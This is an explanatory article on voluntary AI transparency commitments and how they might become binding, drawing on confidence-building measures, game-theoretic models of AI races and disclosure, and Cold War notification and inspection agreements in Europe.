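# Voluntary transparency commitments on AI and how they might become binding agreements

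## Confidence-building measures and binding agreements

Transparency commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises by AI companies and governments to disclose what advanced AI systems can do, how their developers test them for danger, and when something goes seriously wrong. Most of these promises began as voluntary. Supporters hope that rivals who know more about each other will have less reason for mistrust, and so less reason to cut corners in a race. They also hope that voluntary promises will become obligations under a law or a treaty.

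Both hopes come from military diplomacy, and specifically from confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to make their conduct more predictable to each other without limiting their capabilities. For example, when an army moves 20,000 soldiers towards a border for an exercise, it looks to the neighbouring country much like preparation for an attack. If the government announces the dates, place and numbers some weeks ahead, and perhaps invites the neighbour's officers to watch, the neighbour has less cause for alarm and the army keeps all its soldiers and tanks.

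Arms control goes further than confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines arms control as agreements by states to forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. In some cases the distinction is unclear. Horowitz and Scharre follow a classification by Marie-France Desjardins that includes limits on military readiness and operations, so a cap on the size of military exercises would count as a confidence-building measure. Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), puts such caps in a separate category and observes that states have promoted them less often in multilateral talks than measures for transparency or cooperation. Disclosure about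 AI is clearly not arms control, because a company that publishes its test results remains free to build whatever it likes.

### What companies and governments disclose

The disclosures concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability rather than by a fixed threshold for size or computing power, because any such threshold quickly becomes outdated as models improve.

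Developers can disclose a model's capabilities, such as whether it can find flaws in software or give useful help to someone building a biological weapon. They usually do so in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Google favours "model cards" and Microsoft issues "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Readers of a system card learn something about the model without having access to it, so the developer need not reveal how to copy it. But verifying a disclosure requires evidence that the discloser does not control, and a system card supplies none. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California,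 Berkeley, also points out that the cards often described a base model, while outsiders could reach only a version with further safety training. Disclosures between hostile states are even harder to trust, since each state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

Companies can also disclose their safety testing through a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Unlike a system card, which describes one model after the tests, a safety framework sets out the procedure in advance. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes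 differences in where they set the danger thresholds, how often the company tests, and how drastic its response would be. Some companies commit to measures as drastic as deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while others commit only to pausing development.

Incident notification means telling another government, a regulator or the public that a serious AI failure or misuse has occurred. It is the least settled of these disclosures. Participants in the 2023 workshop could not say which events would qualify, though they distinguished a model showing a new and dangerous ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also left open how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

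Companies hold most of this information because they build most of the models. Governments can make promises about their own conduct, for example to publish how their armed forces test AI or to warn another government of an accident. A promise to share what a company knows is harder to keep, because the government first needs a way to get that information from the company.

### What "binding" means

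*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes commitments on three scales instead of using the common division into binding and voluntary. Obligation concerns whether the law binds the actor, so that others may judge its conduct by legal rules and procedures. Precision concerns how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires: "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Similarly, a promise to report any theft of model weights within three days is more precise than a promise to "report serious incidents." Delegation concerns how much authority a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an agency, has to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

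Each scale can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contained Europe's first confidence-building measures, was moderately precise and explicitly had no legal force. Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about agreements between states, so the row for company pledges in the table below extends their scheme.

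| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | None in law from the pledge alone | Varies, and the company picks the wording | None | A voluntary safety framework |
| Politically binding text | Honour only | Varies | Little | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
| Treaty in force | High, though often with a right to withdraw | Varies | Often low | Nuclear test ban, 1963 |
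| Statute | High | Often high | High, through courts and agencies | A US law capping emissions of a pollutant |

A politically binding text is one that governments agree to as an obligation of honour, with no legal force. It is a form of soft law, the written rules that guide conduct without being legally binding. A state that breaks such a text faces reproach and political retaliation but no legal claim. Puscas reports the view of UNIDIR's own specialists that governments come to expect compliance with voluntary reporting, and react sternly when a state abruptly abandons a practice of many years. Treaties, meanwhile, often bind states less firmly than they appear to. Most arms control agreements allow a party to leave if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

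Legal force is also separate from content. A non-binding declaration can have the same wording as a treaty, so hardening a commitment may leave the disclosure as limited as it was. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition too, so that researchers could still ask whether giving a rule legal force makes anyone obey it. Similarly, a law on AI disclosure is evidence that a commitment hardened, but researchers would still need to check whether companies then disclose more.

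Voluntary commitments can become binding by two routes. On the domestic route, a legislature makes companies' promises legal duties. Courts and regulators already exist to interpret and enforce those duties, so obligation and delegation tend to come together, and officials and judges can settle the meaning of a vague phrase such as "serious incident" as they apply it. But a national legislature has limited reach over developers abroad, and its statute need not entitle a rival government to anything beyond what companies publish.

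The other route is agreement between states, which can cover both sides of a rivalry, unlike a domestic statute. Few international courts have real authority, and without one the parties usually interpret vague rules themselves. Precision therefore matters more in a treaty than in a statute. If the text leaves "serious incident" undefined, each government will decide whether its own accident was serious. A treaty also primarily binds governments, so a government that has promised information held by private companies may need a domestic law to obtain it.

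States need not move up all three scales at once. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly vague, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. In human rights, the explicitly aspirational Universal Declaration came first, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights followed. Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can shape what states do and expect of one another until customary law or a harder agreement emerges. They also mention fields in which legal force has stayed the same or declined, and they take no position on whether it tends to grow.

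### How the idea reached AI

Scholars of military technology brought confidence-building measures into the debate on AI. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that governments cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until armies have fought with it. Talks and exchanges of information might help governments learn faster and make dangerous misjudgements less likely. They thought the Cold War measures were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions.

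In a January 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre moved from the general case for confidence-building measures to a list of specific options. One of their worries was a race to the bottom on safety, in which a military that fears falling behind skimps on testing and fields a system that fails. They suggested that states publish how they test military AI while keeping its technical capabilities secret. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, building on Cold War agreements against accidental escalation. They acknowledged that sharing test methods may make an adversary's weapons more reliable, so a government would have to decide whether it fears those more than unreliable ones. They also recognized that a broad code of conduct might weaken the momentum for deeper cooperation instead of leading to it.

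The 2023 workshop moved the discussion from weapons to general-purpose models, and it brought in the companies that build them. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face were among the authors of the proceedings. Their list of measures comprised:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people to identify AI-made material
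- collaborative red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour
- table-top exercises, which simulate a crisis
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues wrote that either AI companies or governments could carry out these measures. They added that safety research can be partly separated from performance research, so rivals could share their safety research while keeping their performance research private.

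The proceedings also contain the claim most relevant to making voluntary commitments binding, which is that confidence-building measures can "start small" and build into formal rules. The reasoning is that small measures need fewer parties, are easier to negotiate, and attract governments that would not stake their credibility on a treaty. The proceedings cite an earlier article by Horowitz and Kahn for the step from small measures to formal rules, but give no worked example. One advantage they list, that states can easily discard a confidence-building measure, makes joining easier but also gives states little reason to count on the measure lasting. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier UNIDIR paper (Puscas, 2022), named the familiar failures: selective implementation, deception, and changes of course after a change in domestic politics.

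Workshop participants also had doubts. Diplomats may not know what companies in their own country can do, and so cannot give assurances about it. Incident sharing needs money and a trusted third party with enough staff. Governments with weaker technology may suspect that the measures favour more advanced states, and no one could explain well what would persuade different states to join.

Later proposals have nonetheless kept the sequence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical path that begins with a joint US-China declaration and initial transparency measures. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building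 measures as the tool available in the meantime.

At a closed UNIDIR workshop in late May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. National AI strategies scored highest for acceptability (3.7) but lower for impact (3.3). Voluntary sharing of good practice in testing and evaluation also scored higher for acceptability (3.5) than for impact (3.2). Agreements on unacceptable risks in particular uses of AI, possibly in a politically binding text, scored highest for impact (3.6) but lower for acceptability (3.2). Talks between militaries scored well on both. A new UN expert group on the subject scored lowest, at 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. Puscas attributes this partly to fear of duplicated work and to small delegations' lack of staff.

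These figures are averages from a select group of states, some differ by only one or two tenths of a point, and Puscas offers them only as an illustration. They fit her conclusion that governments want to talk but disagree about how far to commit themselves. Delegates were more willing to fund other countries' legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (3.3) than to publish information on how such reviews work (3.0). None of the listed proposals would have required a state to disclose what its own systems can do.

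Governments also disagree about how confidence-building measures should relate to binding agreements. One view raised at the workshop was that some measures might become legally binding in the long term. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022 and 2023, several states insisted that such measures must not substitute for a treaty, while others, including Russia, supported the measures without tying them to a treaty.

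## How disclosure affects mistrust and racing

Game theorists have built models to find out when rivals who know more about each other will race less, as supporters of confidence-building measures assume they will. In some of these models, extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

The case for disclosure starts from the security dilemma. A state buys weapons for its own defence. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or attack, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. A guide by BISA, the British International Studies Association, compares this to two strangers who keep reaching for a bigger stick, and adds that some people explain the start of the First World War this way. The equivalent for AI developers would be a shorter testing schedule, because a developer that expects its rival to release early cuts its own tests to keep up.

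In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) separate three causes of conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is a faulty view of what it has done, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it believes. Disclosure may fix one of these without fixing the others. For example, a published test report can show that a developer ran its tests without showing what it plans to do next year.

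### A worked example

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each must decide whether to test it fully or rush its release, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Developer's type and choice | If the other tests | If the other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, tests | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy, rushes | 2 | 1 |
| Untrustworthy, tests | 3 | 0 |
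| Untrustworthy, rushes | 4 | 1 |

A trustworthy developer does best when both developers test. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other testing. Testing then earns it 3*p* on average, and rushing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Testing is better only if 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must exceed one half. Two trustworthy developers who each put the probability at 40 per cent will therefore both rush and get 1 each instead of 3, even though neither wanted to exploit the other.

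An untrustworthy developer rushes whatever it expects the other developer to do, because rushing gives it a higher payoff in either case (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Because a trustworthy developer might be facing an untrustworthy one, it has good reason to keep its estimate of *p* low.

Suppose one developer tries to persuade a trustworthy rival that it will test. The rival will test if persuaded and rush if not. Persuading the rival raises a trustworthy sender's payoff from 1 to 3 and an untrustworthy sender's from 1 to 4, so the untrustworthy sender gains more from being believed. A press release about a company's commitment to safety costs almost nothing, so both types will issue one and readers learn nothing from it. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Unchecked declarations between states have the same weakness. The Soviet Union, for example, made false declarations about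 its biological weapons work.

A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy party would find too costly to imitate. Adding a cost to the message does not help if the cost is the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy developers. If it is below 2, both send the message. If it is between 2 and 3, only the untrustworthy developer does, which is worse than useless to its rival. If it is above 3, neither does. To separate the two types, a signal has to cost the trustworthy developer less than 2 and the untrustworthy one more than 3.

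Verification can create the difference in cost. Suppose developers may publish the test records of their previous model, at a cost of 1 in staff time. The untrustworthy developer skimped on those tests, so it has to forge the records. A checker with independent evidence catches a forgery with probability *q*, and the rival then rushes. Forging brings an average gain of 3(1 − *q*) − 1, which is negative when *q* is above two-thirds. If a forger also pays a fine of 2 when caught, *q* only has to exceed two-fifths. Fines can therefore make up for imperfect checking, but they deter no one if nobody checks, because *q* is then zero.

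### Promises, sunk costs and small steps

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs by taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Sinking costs can work in a crisis, where the more determined state may have more to gain from being believed. It fails in the testing example because the untrustworthy developer has more to gain, and the sunk cost is the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy developers.

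Tying hands suits the example better because only a developer that breaks its promise is penalized. Suppose both developers promise to test, and any developer that breaks the promise is certain to lose more than 1 from its payoff. An untrustworthy developer that rushes then gets less than 3 against a tester and less than 0 against another rusher. Testing is then the best choice for both types of developer, whatever the other developer does, and neither needs to trust the other's motives. This is the theoretical argument for making a voluntary promise legally binding, but it depends heavily on the penalty being certain. With a penalty of 2, someone would have to detect and punish more than half of all breaches to keep the expected penalty above 1.

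Without a penalty, rivals have to rely on trust, which the political scientist Andrew Kydd defined in a 2005 book as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. His earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Testing first, with no assurance about the rival, is such a risk.

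Suppose that in an early round each developer sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will test. Testing lowers a trustworthy developer's average payoff from 1.4 to 1.2, a loss of 0.2, and an untrustworthy developer's from 2.2 to 1.2, a loss of 1. Both would accept these losses to be believed later, when the gain is 2 or 3. If the stakes in the early round were four times as high, the losses would be 0.8 and 4, and only the trustworthy developer would test.

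In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood urged Cold War governments to start with small unilateral steps and take larger ones as the other side reciprocated. A small first step limits what the first mover can lose, but that also makes it safe enough for an untrustworthy rival to take. By this reasoning, the reassurance comes from the later, larger steps. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports that laboratory tests of Kydd's model strongly supported the direction of the effects it predicts, though the participants risked far less than a company or an army would.

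The example also assumes that some developers prefer mutual testing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe conditions in which good intentions might not be enough. When the market is above a critical size, the firms in their model race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value. Learning more about each other's intentions seems unlikely to stop them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices are among the remedies that can help in some environments.

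### When knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger

Disclosing what a rival is able to build can have a different effect from disclosing what it intends or has done. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

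A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

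| Setting | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With no information, every team makes the same calculation. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level *s*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). For the values in the table's first row, this is full safety.

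When capabilities are public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. If it is ahead by Δ, it lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, where the runner-up no longer gains by taking extra risks to overtake it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. When capabilities are private, a team cuts corners only if its own capability is low, so the winner does so only if every team's capability is low. When μ is large, that happens less often than a close contest between the top two teams. The second row shows the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found, which is that public information is safer than private when enmity and μ are both low.

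For policy, the useful comparison is between private and public information, since developers know their own capabilities whatever the disclosure rule. The model also leaves out much of what disclosure is meant to achieve. Teams learn about each other's capabilities, but they never observe each other's testing and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreement.

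Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. They added a measure of decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. Armstrong's model is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

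This change limits the earlier finding. Public information still leads rivals who are close together to cut corners, but it also shows some rivals that they are far apart, and those rivals compete less. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. They also let the loser's work contribute to the danger. This makes every race riskier because each side keeps less of the benefit of its own caution, and because the loser, usually the weaker side, tends to be less careful.

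Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one of their historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but did not demonstrate it. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented this, although it would also have exposed Soviet weakness. They contrast this case with the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, a public demonstration that set off a race between close rivals. These cases illustrate their model more than they test it. Because Sputnik came as a surprise, it might equally show that sudden revelations provoke rivals more than regular disclosure would.

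Emery-Xu and colleagues admitted that AI's decisiveness is hard to measure, and suggested that states probably believe it to be high when they expect rapid, predictable progress. They cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned against hype. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was urging companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. If developers now expect rapid progress, the model implies more danger from capability disclosures between close rivals than it did at publication.

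It may also be too optimistic to expect a party to relax when it learns it is far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, to the opponent's behaviour and to momentum from the first round, though these results came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game in which players risked only their own losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing between a race and a pause, and considers information about what it takes to build superintelligence. Greater certainty about this might encourage a confident frontrunner to race, so a disclosure that clarifies how to build superintelligence could do harm even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead.

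Secrecy also carries risks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the decisiveness model, cites Nick Bostrom's 2017 work on openness for the point that competitive pressure could lead firms or states to close off development entirely. The public and other well-meaning outsiders could then no longer oversee it properly.

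### When rivals can respond to what they learn

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety levels once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, so they have another use for information about capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

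If that risk is low enough, the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is high enough, both can settle on the pace of safety research, no matter how little they can see of each other's work. Between those levels, each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response, but the threat works only if it would notice in time. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' full speed and new models stay hidden inside the company for a year. A firm that cheats then gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Beyond a certain delay, the lead is large enough that the threat no longer deters cheating.

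Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But both competitors could still race, whatever the length of delay, so transparency can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

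The disagreement with Armstrong's model is about whether rivals have an understanding to enforce. Without one, news that a competitor is close is mainly a reason to hurry, but rivals who have agreed to hold back, even tacitly, can use the same news to check whether the agreement is holding.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a narrower kind of disclosure, in which a laboratory publicly warns that it has found a dangerous capability and provides verifiable evidence. The motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Such a warning helps defenders fix the problem. But more advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may speed up in response.

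A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up in response to a warning, so the most advanced laboratories report dangerous findings less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, but the warnings still lower the overall probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points.

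Ding proves that voluntary warnings must reduce the risk if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Reporting is a burden, so the laboratory would stay silent if it expected a warning to make the accident more likely. Outside rewards such as subsidies or good publicity remove that guarantee. When Ding sets the reward high enough, the rival speeds up after every warning and the accident probability rises by 0.077 points.

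At the original level of subsidy, adding a confidential channel to defenders makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large, and the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. These figures come from assumed values, and the rival in the example never learns of a confidential report. Ding also says that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed the release schedule of its competitor OpenAI.

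### Monitoring that reveals too much

Verification can also create a security risk. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be detected, without giving the monitoring side a military advantage so great that exploiting it becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

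They argue that after the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage.

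In the testing example, a trustworthy developer will accept a loss of up to 2 to be believed. If opening its records would also reveal valuable secrets to its rival, the loss may exceed 2, in which case it will refuse, as an untrustworthy developer would. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Verification has to be strict enough to deter deception but narrow enough that trustworthy developers will accept it.

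Better technology may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make monitoring easier, but states can use the same information to gain a military advantage. A commentary in War on the Rocks, which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, adds that some strategic arms control agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. Companies already face a version of this trade-off. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a November 2026 assessment, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

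### Capabilities, testing and incidents

These researchers mostly had weapons or warnings in mind, so the table extends their reasoning to the three kinds of AI disclosure.

| Disclosure | As a signal of intentions | With no agreement to hold back | With an agreement to hold back | Risk of revealing too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Weak | More danger if rivals are close and the race is decisive | Helps rivals to detect cheating | High, above all for unreleased models |
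| Safety testing | Strong if someone checks | Reassures, but a dangerous finding hints at progress | Shows whether a rival is keeping its promises | Moderate, and higher if it includes methods |
| Incidents | Depends on whether others would find out anyway | Helps defenders, but may prompt a rival to speed up | Warns of a shared danger | High until someone fixes the flaw |

Capability disclosures are the hardest to judge, because models of racing support either disclosure or secrecy depending on the state of the race. A system card reaches every competitor at once, including the one most likely to respond by cutting corners. An embedded evaluator could instead confirm, without publishing the details, that a company is keeping to an agreed pace.

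Theory most supports disclosures about safety testing, which concern the conduct that rivals worry about. These disclosures still need checking, and they carry security risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could advance a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive information. For instance, estimating the danger that AI-enabled cyber attacks pose to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

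A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden them. Reports become informative when outsiders have another way to find out what happened. Ding's results support sending the sensitive details confidentially to those who can fix the problem, which provides much of the protection and gives competitors less reason to speed up. But a confidential report will not reassure a rival government that never sees it.

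## Notice of military exercises in Europe

Armies in Cold War Europe held exercises large enough to hide the first moves of an invasion. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) traces the continent's first confidence-building measures to fear of such a surprise attack. Its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), brought together 35 states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. On 1 August 1975 they signed *The Helsinki Final Act*, in which they promised to tell each other about large exercises in advance.

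The promise covered exercises of more than 25,000 troops. A government had to notify all the other signatories at least 21 days ahead, stating the purpose, area and approximate dates of the exercise and the type and number of forces. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of its territory west of the Urals. Governments could decide for themselves whether to report smaller exercises or major troop movements, whom to invite as observers, and what to show them. Nobody had a right to carry out inspections. The text describes notification as resting "upon a voluntary basis."

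These measures owed much to smaller countries, unlike the 1963 hotline, which Moscow and Washington set up for their own use. Darilek (1998) writes that neutral and non-aligned states championed the measures and that neither superpower genuinely welcomed them. NATO's members wanted some military content in the Final Act, but excluded any limit on military activity and made sure the measures would not interfere with their plans to reinforce Europe.

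### Compliance in the Helsinki years

NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), a confidential paper that the alliance later declassified, contains the best count of early compliance. The count covers the period from the signing of the Final Act to early 1979.

| Group | Notices of exercises above 25,000 troops | Of these, with observers invited | Notices of smaller exercises |
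|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Warsaw Pact | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Neutral and non-aligned | 1 | 1 | 7 |

According to NATO's study, every state that held an exercise above the threshold gave notice of it. NATO was not neutral, but it wrote the study for its own officials and had no obvious reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The British defence secretary's figures for March 1978, in the parliamentary record (Hansard 1978), are close to NATO's list for that date: seven exercises by NATO, six by the Warsaw Pact and one by a non-aligned country.

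The Warsaw Pact countries did what the promise required and little more. Their notices contained much less detail than NATO's. Observers at their exercises often had only a few hours, heard poor briefings and watched staged demonstrations. Hungary reported two smaller exercises in 1976, one a day ahead and the other on the day it began. Romania argued loudly for stronger measures but never reported an exercise or accepted an invitation to observe one. Outside the Pact, Switzerland refused to report smaller exercises for security reasons. No country inside or outside the two alliances reported a major troop movement as such.

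American officials saw the Soviet record somewhat differently. According to a State Department cable published by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, the Soviet Union agreed to the measures grudgingly and then treated them "quite positively at first." In a background paper that Unredacted also discusses, the department almost complained that Moscow was notifying exercises more vigorously than NATO was. The department seems to have suspected that the Soviets wanted a bargaining chip for the next CSCE meeting, in Belgrade. Giving three weeks' notice of an exercise was too easy to be a convincing signal of Soviet intentions. NATO's study concluded that it was too early to tell whether the measures had increased confidence, and that they could probably do little to resolve a crisis.

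Soviet-bloc notices became less informative in 1980. The Warsaw Pact announced an exercise called Brotherhood in Arms without giving exact dates or inviting observers, and Hungary gave only 24 hours' notice, orally, of a joint exercise with 18,000 troops (NATO, 1980). In March 1981 the Pact was holding another exercise, Soyuz 81, in and around Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging the communist government. When talks between the government and Solidarity broke down after police beat trade unionists in Bydgoszcz, the Polish authorities announced that the exercise would continue (NATO, 1981). The United States warned the Soviet Union not to intervene.

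Nobody had given notice of Soyuz 81, and it is not clear that anybody had to. A British minister told parliament there was no evidence that the exercise exceeded 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1981), the threshold above which the Helsinki signatories had promised to give notice. Because the threshold was based on size, a smaller exercise could put pressure on Poland during a political crisis, through its location and timing, without breaking the promise.

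The clearest breach came that September, when the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad 81 in the west of the country. Moscow announced it on 14 August, 21 days before it began, but left out the number of troops and the types of unit. Western diplomats asked the Soviet foreign and defence ministries for the missing details without success, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981). A British minister told parliament that Soviet press reports later put the number of troops at about 100,000 and that Moscow had invited no observers (Hansard, 1982).

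In a report to Congress, Reagan (1984) found that the inadequate notice violated a Soviet "political commitment." He also accused the Soviet Union of violating legal obligations, including the ban on biological weapons. The United States responded to both kinds of violation by continuing to press the Soviet Union through diplomatic channels. Violating a legal obligation was the more serious accusation, but the United States had no court where it could bring the case.

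### Inspections that no state could refuse

The Final Act said that experience might lead to "developing and enlarging" the measures, and it called for follow-up meetings. At the Belgrade meeting in 1977 and 1978, Western, neutral and Romanian delegates tried to use that sentence to expand the measures. The Soviet Union and its other allies blocked them, arguing that two years of experience was too little. Eastern delegates also suspected that Western requests for fuller notices were meant to gather intelligence. This was an early case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

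The next follow-up meeting, in Madrid, lasted from 1980 to 1983 and was more productive. It called a special conference in Stockholm to negotiate measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe as far as the Urals. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had offered in February 1981 to extend the zone that far if Western states extended theirs accordingly.

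NATO presented its proposals, including on-site inspection, a week after the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations, such as a renewed promise not to use force, and this disagreement took up the first 18 months. An agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986). The delegates had to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and reached agreement three days later.

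The inspection rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) are far more precise than anything in the Final Act. They were the first of these measures to let a government collect its own evidence on another's territory. A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The other government had to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They had to send their report to all 35 states.

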